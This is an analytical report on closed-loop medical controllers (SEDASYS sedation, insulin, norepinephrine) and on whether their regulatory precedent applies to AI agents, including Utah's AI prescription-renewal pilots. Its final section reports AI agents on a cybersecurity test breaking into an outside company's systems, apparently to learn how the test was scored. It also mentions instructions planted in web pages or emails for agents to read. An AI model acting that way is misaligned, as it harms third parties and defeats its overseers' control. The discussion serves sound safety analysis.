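| Average score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 | 0.004 |
| Average score, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 | 0.315 |
| Deeper sedation than intended, all patients | 2.4% | 1.0% | Not stated |

The colonoscopy result is strong, though it depends heavily on a few patients and sites. Two sites accounted for about four-fifths of the control group's total score, but the FDA found that the difference remained significant without them. In upper endoscopy, the difference could easily be due to chance.

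It is less clear that the machine's control of propofol produced the benefit. Apnea lasting more than 30 seconds occurred in 35% of colonoscopy patients with SEDASYS and 33% without it. Both groups received at least 2 liters of oxygen a minute, but only SEDASYS increased the flow automatically. The extra oxygen may have kept some patients' blood oxygen up even though they stopped breathing about as often.

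Twelve SEDASYS patients and five control patients became more deeply sedated than intended, and some did not respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. With so few cases, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. No SEDASYS patient died or went to hospital as a result. The episodes were important despite their small number because the machine was meant for teams not trained to manage general anesthesia.

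After colonoscopy, patients recovered in an average of 2.7 minutes with SEDASYS and 6.3 minutes without it, and doctors were more satisfied with SEDASYS. Propofol itself probably explains much of this. The trial changed the drug, the pump, the monitoring and the oxygen supply together, so it can't isolate the effect of automation. That would have required a third group that received propofol from the same kind of nurse using an ordinary pump.

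The trial also did not compare SEDASYS with sedation by the anesthesia professionals it was supposed to make unnecessary. Many US patients were already getting propofol from an anesthesiologist or a nurse anesthetist, who could sedate them more deeply and rescue them if they stopped breathing. The trial provides good evidence that a gastroenterology team could maintain better oxygen levels in colonoscopy patients with SEDASYS than with its usual drugs, but it did not test whether patients would be as safe or as comfortable as with an anesthesiologist.

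### Rejection, appeal and approval

FDA's advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in May 2009 for approval with conditions, including special training and a team member whose only job was to manage the sedation. FDA nevertheless told the company in February 2010 that the device was not approvable, as The Hospitalist reported. Its summary gives three reasons: letting a wider group of staff give propofol was not justified given the episodes of deep sedation, no clinical study had tested whether the company's training program worked, and extra airway training was not enough for staff who couldn't manage general anesthesia. European and Canadian regulators approved the device in May 2010.

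The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the rejection. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, the society objected to the lack of safety data, limits in how the machine measured oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and its inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness.

The manufacturer's side replied that critics had the wrong kind of sedation in mind. Randy Hickle, the anesthesiologist who originated the idea for SEDASYS, said that anesthesiologists typically use propofol for deep sedation, whereas the system aimed for minimal to moderate sedation and responded rapidly to signs of trouble (*Sedasys launches computer assisted personalized sedation system*, Becker's ASC Review). The trial's lead investigator, a paid consultant to Johnson & Johnson, argued that simple cases don't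 need the most highly skilled staff (*FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System*, Johnson & Johnson, 2013).

Both sides had money at stake. The society's members earned fees from the work the machine would take away, but the trial supported their point about loss of consciousness. The manufacturer could fairly answer that the episodes were brief and caused no serious harm. It also claimed in its announcement that SEDASYS reduced the risks associated with oversedation. SEDASYS did reduce low oxygen in colonoscopy, but oversedation itself was, if anything, more common.

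Ethicon appealed, and FDA scheduled a public hearing for December 14, 2011, but the hearing never took place. FDAnews reported in *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011) that the company withdrew its appeal when the agency agreed to review the application again. FDA approved SEDASYS on May 3, 2013, for healthy adults and those with mild disease.

FDA's approval required an anesthesia professional to be on site and immediately available in an emergency, and the person giving the sedation had to be trained in propofol's effects on the heart and breathing. FDA also set out two further studies that might allow the company to get the on-site requirement removed. One would enroll 866 patients and record how staff responded to alarms. A single confirmed failure to respond could keep the requirement in place. The other would enroll 7,430 patients and count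 how often an anesthesia professional had to rescue a patient's airway. Two rescues, or one caused by poor training, would be too many for the requirement to be removed.

These tests were demanding, and they measured the right thing, because whether a hospital can do without an anesthesiologist depends on what the remaining staff do when the alarm sounds. A study of the machine's dosing alone could not show that.

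### SEDASYS in use

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle was the first US hospital to use SEDASYS routinely, starting in September 2014. *The First US Clinical Experience With Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation* (Lin, Kozarek and colleagues, 2017), a study by the hospital's staff, compared 244 early SEDASYS patients with 328 who had midazolam and the opioid fentanyl during the same period. Average recovery time was 26.4 minutes with SEDASYS and 39.1 without it. Marked undersedation was about equally common, with 5 cases in the SEDASYS group and 8 in the other.

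The hospital's larger study, by Lin, La Selva and colleagues, covered 2,677 colonoscopies over a year. Doctors completed 98.8% of them, about the same as the year before. Two patients needed brief help breathing with a mask. The doctor called an anesthesiologist for one of them, but that patient recovered before the anesthesiologist had to intervene. The hospital had no complication data for the earlier patients to compare with these results. It gave SEDASYS only to low-risk patients, and several of the researchers had consulted for the manufacturer. The results suggest that an experienced hospital could use the machine safely on carefully selected patients.

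### Why it failed commercially

Ethicon announced in March 2016 that it was leaving the business. According to Gapinski (2016), the company denied that safety was a factor and said it wanted to invest elsewhere. The machine had undergone a Class I recall in May 2015 for a fault unrelated to dosing. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, which republishes FDA data, records that disinfecting methods not in the instructions had damaged the control unit's plastic.

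*Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* attributes SEDASYS's failure to the sedation it provided. The machine could lower the dose but not raise it, its dosing schedule was too slow for short procedures, and FDA allowed only moderate sedation. The complaint about speed is plausible, since procedures in the two early studies averaged less than seven minutes, while the loading dose and the wait between increases each took three. Yet only 4 of Seattle's 2,677 colonoscopy patients were markedly agitated or uncomfortable from too little sedation. Upper endoscopy was harder, and doctors who used the machine for it were more satisfied only with recovery. Seattle's doctors were also comparing SEDASYS with midazolam, and doctors used to deep sedation from an anesthesiologist may have been harder to please.

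Payment rules explain more. Carl Noback, medical director of an anesthesia services company, told Gapinski that SEDASYS cost $150 to $200 per case, while an anesthesia professional cost $600 to $2,000. But the professional billed separately, and the facility had to cover SEDASYS out of its fixed payment for the procedure. Replacing the professional would therefore save at least $400 per case overall but leave the facility up to $200 worse off. The machine itself could cost $200,000.

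Faster recovery offset some of the cost. Seattle saved over $14,000 a month in overtime for recovery-room staff, but at Noback's prices, SEDASYS would have cost about $33,000 to $45,000 a month for the colonoscopies in the one-year study. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used the machine for every eligible colonoscopy patient. Because of the cost of disposable parts and the longer set-up, it later reserved the machine for patients who were hard to sedate.

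NCSES's *Case study*, from the US government's statistics center for science and engineering, attributes the failure to a lack of demand, citing anesthesiologists' opposition and the few procedures the machine could be used for. The opposition probably did the most harm by shaping the conditions of approval. Clinics with no anesthesia professional on site had the most to gain from SEDASYS but were not allowed to use it, and hospitals that had one still had to keep that person available. Fear of lawsuits may have discouraged others. But professional resistance doesn't explain why Loma Linda cut back, since it had already accepted the idea.

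The anesthesiologists had also softened their position by the end. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, a former president of the society who chaired its review of SEDASYS, told Gapinski he was disappointed by the withdrawal and saw a future for computerized sedation that made patients safer.

### What replaced it

The Seattle hospital kept the staffing arrangement after Ethicon abandoned the machine. In late 2016, as the company closed its sedation division, the hospital's nurses began giving propofol through ordinary programmable pumps, under the same dosing and safety rules. They had treated more than 200 patients this way when Lin and colleagues wrote their one-year report. Lin and colleagues attributed the change to enthusiasm among nurses, doctors and patients for propofol without an anesthesiologist. The staff were evidently willing to work without the machine's automatic dose reductions, but 200 cases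 are far too few to show that patients are as safe without them.

Other hospitals have relied on training as well. *Feasibility and Safety Profile of Non‐anesthesiologist‐administered Propofol During Colorectal Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* describes 454 procedures to remove growths from the bowel at a single center. Gastroenterologists there may give propofol after a lecture from an anesthesiologist and a test, with no minimum number of supervised cases. An assisting physician and a nurse, neither of whom performs the procedure, give the drug and watch the patient. This arrangement replaces the anesthesiologist without automating the dose, but it requires a second doctor.

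## Closed loops in intensive care and the choice of target

SEDASYS had no target depth of sedation, so nobody could measure how well it reached one, but the controllers researchers have tested in intensive care do have targets, such as a blood glucose range or a blood pressure. As with BIS in anesthesia, a trial can show that a controller keeps patients closer to the target than staff do without showing that the target is good for them. If the target is wrong, a more accurate controller does more harm because it keeps the patient at the wrong level for more of the day.

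### Tight glucose control

Severe illness raises blood glucose, even in people who have never had diabetes. In 2001, *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients* reported a trial in Leuven, Belgium, that tested whether lowering it to normal would help. The trial enrolled 1,548 adults on ventilators in a surgical intensive care unit. One group received enough insulin to keep glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL. The other received insulin only when glucose went above 215, and staff then kept it between 180 and 200. In the first group, 4.6% died in intensive care, compared with 8.0% in the second. Nearly all the benefit was in patients who stayed more than five days.

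The NICE-SUGAR trial tested almost the same target in 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals and found the opposite. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) compared a range of 81 to 108 mg/dL with a target of 180 or less. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tight-control group and 24.9% of the conventional group had died (odds ratio 1.14; 95% confidence interval, 1.02 to 1.28), or about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. Severe hypoglycemia, a reading of 40 mg/dL or less, occurred in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the conventional group.

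The comparison groups help explain the conflict. Glucose in NICE-SUGAR's conventional group averaged 144 mg/dL, well below the target of 180 to 200 in Leuven's comparison group, so tight control had less to improve on. Feeding also differed. *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges* points out that in the early trials with good results, patients were fed through a vein soon after admission. This practice raises glucose, and hospitals have since largely stopped it.

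NICE-SUGAR also couldn't separate the effect of the target from the effect of the method used to reach it. The tight-control group averaged 115 mg/dL, slightly above the top of its range, and about one in 15 of its patients had severe hypoglycemia. The extra deaths might have come from normal glucose itself or from the insulin overdoses staff gave while trying to reach it.

### A better method with the same target

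TGC-fast, published in 2023, came closer to separating the two. It used LOGIC-Insulin, a program that recommends an insulin rate to the nurse. An earlier trial of the program, *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, enrolled 1,550 patients. Their average glucose was 111 mg/dL with the software and 119 mg/dL when trained nurses worked out the doses themselves. The software group did much better on a score that penalizes readings outside the target range (10.8 compared with 17.1, where lower is better).

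TGC-fast enrolled 9,230 patients, none of whom received early intravenous feeding. Median morning glucose was 107 mg/dL with tight control and 140 mg/dL with liberal control. Severe hypoglycemia occurred in 1.0% of the tight-control group and 0.7% of the liberal-control group, a far smaller gap than in NICE-SUGAR. Patients in both groups needed intensive care for about the same length of time, and 90-day mortality was 10.5% with tight control and 10.1% with liberal control.

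So the software reached the target with little severe hypoglycemia, and patients did neither better nor worse. TGC-fast is consistent with the idea that hypoglycemia caused the extra deaths in NICE-SUGAR, but doesn't prove it, because its patients were much less likely to die to begin with. It is clearer that a hospital that feeds patients in the current way has little reason to aim for 80 to 110 mg/dL, even with good software.

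### Automatic insulin in hospital

In all of these trials, a nurse had to carry out the calculated dose, even at Finfer and colleagues' hospitals, which used dosing algorithms on a website. *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements* (Leelarathna, English and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that removed this step for 12 intensive care patients in Cambridge. Every five minutes, a laptop set the rates of two pumps, one for insulin and one for dextrose, a sugar solution that raises glucose. The software limited insulin to 50 units an hour and prompted staff to do a blood test every one to six hours, or more often if the sensor had been inaccurate.

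Over 48 hours, these patients spent 54% of the time between 108 and 144 mg/dL, compared with 19% for 12 patients whose nurses followed a paper chart. But the chart aimed for 126 to 180, so nurses could follow it perfectly while their patients' glucose stayed above 144. The wider range of 72 to 180 gives a fairer comparison. The two groups spent 93% and 73% of the time in that range. Nobody in either group had hypoglycemia.

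Insulin is easier to automate on general wards because the patients are less ill and the usual care is often poor. Bally, Thabit and Hovorka (2018) randomly assigned 136 adults with type 2 diabetes to a fully closed loop or to ordinary insulin injections. Patients using the loop had glucose between 100 and 180 mg/dL for 65.8% of the time, compared with 41.5% for those given injections, a gain of almost six hours a day. Time below 54 mg/dL was similar in both groups, and nobody had severe hypoglycemia. But with only 70 patients in the closed-loop group, the true rate of severe hypoglycemia could still be as high as about 4%.

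Boughton, Bally and colleagues (2019), in *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support*, tested the approach in people fed by tube or vein, whose feeding may stop without warning. *Closed-loop management of inpatient hyperglycemia* reports that these patients spent 68% of the time in the target glucose range with the loop and 36% with standard care.

| Trial | Patients | Who or what gave the insulin | Range tested (mg/dL) |
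|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven (2001) | 1,548 | Staff | 80–110 |
| NICE-SUGAR (2009) | 6,104 | Staff, guided by an algorithm | 81–108 |
| LOGIC-2 | 1,550 | Nurses, advised by software | 80–110 or 90–145 |
| TGC-fast (2023) | 9,230 | Nurses, advised by software | 80–110 |
| Leelarathna and colleagues | 24 | Closed loop | 108–144 |
| Bally and colleagues | 136 | Closed loop | 100–180 |
| Boughton and colleagues | 43 | Closed loop | 100–180 |

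The three trials of automatic delivery together enrolled 203 patients, far too few to show an effect on infections or deaths. They are good evidence that a controller can reach a moderate glucose target in hospital. The uncertainty about infections and deaths is less worrying with a moderate target, because the ward patients' glucose stayed well above the target range for NICE-SUGAR's tight-control group.

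### From arterial pressure to a norepinephrine rate

Norepinephrine is a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. It acts within a minute or two, and nurses and anesthesiologists normally adjust it by hand. A closed loop measures mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) through a thin tube in an artery and adjusts the norepinephrine pump's speed.

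In *Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management*, Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2021) tested such a loop during abdominal and orthopedic surgery. Their controller combines PID control with a set of rules. They randomly assigned 38 patients to the loop or to manual control. The target in both groups was the patient's own blood pressure before surgery. Pressure was more than 10% below target for a median of 1.2% of the operation with the loop, compared with 21.5% under manual control. The loop changed the norepinephrine rate more than 1,000 times per patient, while anesthesiologists changed it a median of 15 times.

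Minor complications occurred in 42% of the loop group and 58% of the manual group. The difference of 16 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 48 points in the loop's favor to 16 against it, so the trial provides almost no evidence about complications. The pressure result is much stronger, though probably inflated. The lead investigator supervised every patient on the loop, while anesthesiologists outside the study managed the others. The researchers had expected, based on their earlier data, that patients under manual control would spend about 12% of the time in hypotension (low blood pressure), but the figure was 21.5%. Three of the researchers also had a stake in a company developing closed-loop systems.

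In a July 2026 meta-analysis, Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, combined this trial with five others. Their text counts only one of the six as an intensive care trial, but their own table places four there:

| Year and setting | Patients | How long the loop ran | Effect on patients |
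|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, intensive care: septic shock | 39 | Until norepinephrine stopped | No clear difference in 28-day survival |
| 2021, during abdominal surgery | 30 | Whole operation | No clear difference in length of stay |
| 2021, during abdominal or orthopedic surgery | 38 | Whole operation | No clear difference in complications |
| 2022, intensive care: after heart surgery | 37 | 2 hours | No clear difference in length of stay |
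| 2024, intensive care: after abdominal surgery | 53 | 2 hours | No clear difference in length of stay |
| 2024, intensive care: severe brain injury | 18 | 4 hours | Length of stay not reported |

On average, closed loops increased time on target by 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 20 to 47) and reduced time in hypotension by 18 points (8 to 29). The risk ratio for major complications was 0.73, but the interval ran from 0.15 to 3.44. Several of these trials had no realistic chance of showing a clinical benefit. Two hours of steadier pressure is unlikely to shorten a three-day stay in intensive care by enough for a trial of 53 people to detect it.

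The septic shock trial appears to be an exception. Merouani, Guignard and colleagues (2008), in *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, used fuzzy logic to reduce the drug as patients recovered. Shock lasted a median of 28.5 hours with the loop and 57.5 hours when doctors chose the rate. But the researchers counted shock as over when norepinephrine stopped, and the controller decided when to reduce it. The difference may only mean that doctors leave the drug running longer than necessary. Stopping it sooner is still useful, even if patients don't recover faster.

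### Is steady pressure the right goal?

Patients whose blood pressure falls during surgery are more likely to have kidney or heart injury and to die. According to Critical Care Reviews, it remains uncertain whether low pressure causes this harm or is mainly a sign that the patient was already at high risk. If it is mainly a sign, raising the pressure will do little for the patient.

Trials of blood pressure targets have given mixed results. INPRESS, published in 2017, found less organ dysfunction when doctors kept pressure close to the patient's usual level, and Joosten and colleagues based their approach on it. Two large trials in 2025 were less encouraging. In PRETREAT, anesthesiologists acted early to prevent hypotension in at-risk patients, but this did not reduce disability six months later. In IMPROVE-multi, setting the target from each patient's nighttime pressure did not reduce complications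 in major abdominal surgery compared with routine care.

By contrast, NYSORA's *early norepinephrine a better way to induce* reports that in a third trial from 2025, starting norepinephrine early reduced both hypotension and complications in high-risk abdominal surgery. The benefit of preventing hypotension may therefore depend on the patient, the timing or the drug. The evidence doesn't justify automating norepinephrine to prevent complications, but saving staff time could be a sufficient reason if the loop proves safe.

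Closed loops could also help settle the argument. When staff adjust blood pressure by hand, it drifts in and out of range in both groups of a trial, so the groups may differ too little to reveal an effect. A controller that keeps pressure on target 97% of the time, as Joosten and colleagues' did, could keep the two groups' pressures distinct. The LOGIC-Insulin algorithm did much the same for glucose in the TGC-fast trial.

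Someone also has to choose which pressure to control. In *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, a norepinephrine loop regulated systolic pressure, the peak pressure in each heartbeat, instead of the mean. It kept the pressure of 12 surgical patients within 10% of a 130 mmHg target for a median of 92% of the time. The controller works with either measure, so its accuracy isn't evidence that doctors should use one rather than the other.

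### Fluids and test doses

Low blood pressure can also mean that too little blood is circulating, in which case the patient needs fluid. Up to a point, a fuller heart pumps more blood with each beat. Beyond that point, extra fluid doesn't increase the amount pumped and can collect in the lungs and other tissues. Patients reach that point at different volumes, and *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* (Gholami, Haddad and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one reason for both under- and overtreatment.

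A fluid controller can find this point by experiment. Suppose a patient's heart pumps 60 milliliters per beat, and the rule is to continue as long as each test dose raises that volume by at least 10%. The controller gives 100 milliliters of fluid, and the volume rises to 67 milliliters, an increase of 12%. It gives another 100, and the volume rises to 69, an increase of only 3%. The controller stops giving fluid but keeps monitoring the volume. If the volume later drops, it gives another test dose.

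In *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy*, the system gave fluid without human intervention. In Joosten and colleagues' 2021 trial, the software only recommended each dose of fluid, and the anesthesiologist decided whether to give it. Only norepinephrine was on a closed loop. The two kinds of system may calculate doses in almost the same way. Joosten and colleagues write that their advisory software has the same core algorithm as their earlier closed loop, so an anesthesiologist who accepted every recommendation would give the same treatment as the closed loop, slightly later.

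In practice, staff don't accept every recommendation. Even in studies designed to test this kind of fluid management, they followed the protocol only 60% to 87% of the time, according to the pilot study. Some of those departures were probably lapses and others good judgment, and automatic delivery would eliminate both.

### When steady pressure hides bleeding

Mean arterial pressure is approximately the flow of blood from the heart multiplied by the resistance of the blood vessels:

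pressure = flow × resistance

Suppose a patient's heart pumps 5 liters a minute and the resistance is 15 units, so the pressure is 75 mmHg. The patient starts to bleed internally, and flow drops to 4 liters. Pressure would fall to 60, but the controller gives norepinephrine until resistance reaches 18.75, and the pressure returns to 75. If flow drops to 3 liters, resistance has to reach 25 to keep the pressure at 75. The pressure on the monitor barely changes while the patient loses 40% of the blood flow to their organs.

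With manual control, the falling pressure would make someone look for the cause, and a nurse who had to raise the norepinephrine for the third time in 20 minutes would probably do the same. A controller that makes 1,000 small changes removes both prompts, unless its display draws attention to the rising dose. The norepinephrine rate therefore becomes as important a sign as the pressure used to be. A sensible design would sound an alarm when the rate climbs quickly, even if the pressure is on target, and would limit how far the controller can raise the rate before a clinician examines the patient.

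Joosten and colleagues acknowledge that vasopressors can mask a loss of blood volume. Their results are somewhat reassuring, because patients on the loop lost about twice as much blood as the others yet had better blood flow. But the fluid software was also tracking flow and the lead investigator was in the room, so the trial doesn't show what a norepinephrine loop would do alone. The researchers attribute the extra bleeding to chance but can't rule out that the treatment contributed.

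A fluid loop is better suited to bleeding, since it replaces some of what the patient is losing. In *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness* (Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues, 2011), 20 anesthesiologists managed a simulated patient who lost 2 liters of blood in 20 minutes. A week later, they repeated the case while a closed loop secretly controlled the fluids, and it intervened significantly earlier than they had. But fluid doesn't stop bleeding or carry oxygen as blood does. The loop's early treatment could give a surgeon more time to find the source of the bleeding, or it could delay the search.

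### Two loops in one patient

FDA's guidance warns that a loop that gives an anesthetic and one that raises blood pressure can interfere with each other. This interference can increase both doses. Suppose one controller gives propofol to keep BIS at 50 and another gives norepinephrine to keep mean pressure at 75 mmHg. During a painful part of the operation, BIS rises to 60. The first controller increases propofol from 5 to 6 milligrams per kilogram per hour, and BIS returns to 50. Propofol also relaxes the blood vessels, so pressure falls to 67. The second controller doubles the norepinephrine, from 0.04 to 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and pressure returns to 75. Both readings are now on target, but the patient is receiving more of both drugs.

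The interaction can also run in the other direction. Experiments in sheep suggest that norepinephrine can lower the concentration of propofol in the blood, probably because greater blood flow helps the body clear it. Suppose the extra norepinephrine means that the patient needs another 0.2 milligrams of propofol. That lowers the pressure again, which requires more norepinephrine, and so on. The total increase in propofol is

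1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 milligrams per kilogram per hour

With a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the total would be 2. With a factor of 1 or more, the doses would keep rising until one controller reached its limit. Even with a small factor, pressure can overshoot when the painful stage ends, because the first controller cuts the propofol before the second adjusts its dose.

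A false reading is more dangerous. If tense forehead muscles had raised BIS to 60 in a patient who was already deeply unconscious, the extra propofol would be an overdose. Falling blood pressure would normally alert the anesthesiologist, but the norepinephrine loop would correct it within minutes, so the overdose could go unnoticed with both controllers working as designed.

One remedy is for the controllers to share information. For example, the propofol controller could be programmed not to increase the dose while norepinephrine was rising, and to alert the anesthesiologist to check the patient. Joosten and colleagues argue that an ideal system would account for blood volume, depth of anesthesia, heart rate and heart function as well as pressure. Researchers have run several loops at once, as in the 2020 trial of anesthesia, fluids and ventilation, but that trial was too small to reveal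 rare interactions.

### What hospitals can use

US regulators have gone further in authorizing advisory software than automatic control. In November 2020, FDA authorized the advisory fluid software from Joosten and colleagues' trial through the De Novo route, as a class II device. No closed-loop system for norepinephrine appears to have reached the US market since. The norepinephrine loop in the 2021 trial ran on a Windows laptop connected to a syringe pump, with a second syringe of norepinephrine ready in case it failed.

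Before a manufacturer can sell such a loop, it will need evidence from its use by ordinary clinical staff, including how quickly they notice that a patient with normal blood pressure is deteriorating. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues call for larger trials in routine practice to find out whether steadier pressure prevents complications. They also cite another 2026 review, by Chiou and colleagues, of eight trials and 640 patients. That review also found better control of blood pressure, but many of its patients were women having cesarean sections, whose pressure falls for a different reason than it does in septic shock.

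## Does the precedent carry over to AI agents?

A norepinephrine controller may change a patient's dose a thousand times during an operation, but it can't do anything else. An AI agent, a system usually built on a large language model, has a much wider choice of actions. It pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a database. If a clinic asked an agent to fill canceled appointments, the agent would decide whom to contact, what to write and which bookings to move.

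Few sources compare closed-loop drug delivery with such agents directly. Ngabonziza and colleagues come fairly close. They group glucose controllers with self-driving cars and warn that such systems can become unsafe when people use them in ways nobody has tested. The argument from precedent therefore has to be assembled from its parts:

1. Closed-loop systems received authority over a narrow quantity that a sensor could measure.
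2. Limits bounded each action.
3. The systems could detect many faults and hand control back to a person.
4. Manufacturers produced evidence before regulators extended the authority.
5. Developers and regulators can reproduce these conditions for AI agents.

The history of insulin delivery largely supports the first four statements, so the dispute is mainly about the last one. Utah has authorized several systems that fall between an insulin pump and a general agent, which makes them a useful test.

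### Narrow measurements and bounded actions

An insulin controller outputs one number, the amount of insulin to deliver next, so an engineer can cap that number and calculate the worst case. An AI agent's actions have no common scale. A clinic could cap the money an agent spends or the number of emails it sends, but a single email can still disclose a diagnosis to the wrong person.

Mistakes also accumulate differently in AI agents than in insulin controllers. If an agent makes 50 choices to finish a task, gets each one right 99% of the time and never corrects an error, it finishes without a mistake only about 60% of the time. An insulin controller can offset a slightly wrong dose after later readings. Agents can check some of their work too, for example by running tests on software they wrote, but many tasks offer no such check.

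An AI agent's target may also be unclear. If an agent is told to "keep our patients happy," two managers might score the same week of its work quite differently. Even a precise target can be the wrong one, as the trials of tight glucose control showed.

One reply is that a developer can narrow what an agent may do. Since January 2026, software from Doctronic, a New York startup, has processed requests to renew prescriptions in Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, allows the software to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

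*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 eligible drugs. That allows at most 576 combinations of drug and duration, and a clinician has already chosen the dose. If renewal isn't appropriate, the software escalates the request to a physician. The software can therefore hold an open-ended conversation with a patient while having only a short list of possible actions.

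A short list doesn't make every action on it safe. In May 2026, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. It also proposed that the software ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs before renewing blood thinners such as apixaban, and send the request to a physician if any answer is yes. Utah has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

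Narrowing an agent also makes it less useful, and the precedent fits best where the system is least like a general agent. Doctronic's software resembles a dose controller because the agreement removes most of the freedom that makes agents useful. The clinic's scheduling agent might still work under similar limits, but an agent that handles whatever arrives in an inbox would become a different product.

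### Detecting faults and handing back control

Insulin systems are good at detecting missing readings but bad at detecting steady, plausible errors. Doctronic's software has a similar weakness. It verifies the patient's identity, reads a photo of the prescription label and checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. Conflicting information or signs of a drug-related problem trigger an escalation, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

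Those triggers can respond only to information the software receives. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a record of dispensed drugs leaves out recent laboratory results, trends in blood pressure and new diagnoses the patient may not mention. Someone with early kidney disease may feel well and answer every question honestly, in which case the answers are consistent and nothing triggers an escalation.

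The office decided not to require access to patients' health records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, but let them decline both. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and noted that pharmacists in the state are already allowed to give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. This is a reasonable argument about access, but the office also acknowledged that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

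The renewal system isn't a closed loop either, because it doesn't measure the patient's response and adjust the drug after it issues a 90-day renewal. An insulin controller would receive almost 26,000 readings in the same period. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who falls because of low blood pressure may never connect the fall with the renewal.

Faults are harder to detect when someone is trying to cause them. Even insulin users who enter false carbohydrate amounts do not want to be harmed. A person seeking a drug may lie to get it, and an agent that reads web pages or emails may encounter instructions that a stranger planted there. The Utah office's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, disclosed that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to adversarial use. The office judged that the safeguards still made harm to typical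 users unlikely. But a long run of correct renewals for honest patients provides little evidence about how the system would handle someone who keeps changing their story until one version works.

A general agent can do damage well outside its task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an AI company whose systems were not part of the test. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had likely carried it out. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

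A faulty pump delivers the wrong amount of one drug. These agents took a kind of action that nobody had authorized, so a cap on any single quantity would not have stopped them. Defenders of narrow systems can fairly reply that the agents had hacking tools because they were taking a hacking test, and that software for renewing prescriptions has no such tools. Control over an agent's tools is therefore the nearest equivalent of a dose limit, and the premise about fault detection is much weaker for agents with broad access.

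### Evidence before authority

The FDA generally wanted a trial before it gave an insulin controller more authority, whereas Utah lets companies treat patients while they collect the evidence. Under its agreements with these companies, the state changes or waives particular rules for an initial period of up to 12 months. Utah's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes gathering evidence as the main reason for the agreements. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signaled it did not plan to intervene.

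Physicians review the software's decisions in place of a trial, and the amount of review shrinks in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published the terms for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes Nolla Health's pilot, in which software began writing first-time prescriptions in October 2026.

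| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Assess acne and prescribe eight creams, gels or similar products |
| Physician reviews before issue | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
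| Long-term review | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | Measured, but with no figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the software to block the request or refer the patient to a clinician. Nolla's software has more authority than Legion's because it can start a treatment, yet it has to pass an easier test. The office reasons that the required evidence should increase with the harm a wrong answer could do and the difficulty of undoing it. An unsuitable acne cream usually causes redness or peeling, so the easier test is defensible.

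Utah published Doctronic's first five months of results in May 2026, while physicians were still reviewing every request. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal 97% of the time.

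Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% threshold, though that comparison is a little harsh because physicians also disagree with each other. The State of Utah reported in slides for the medical board that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. But if physicians disagree that often, agreement with a physician is a rough measure of safety.

The measure is also weak because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent evaluation. They judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so they might not know about a symptom the software had failed to ask about. GlucOS has a similar weakness because its supervisor and network share a sensor.

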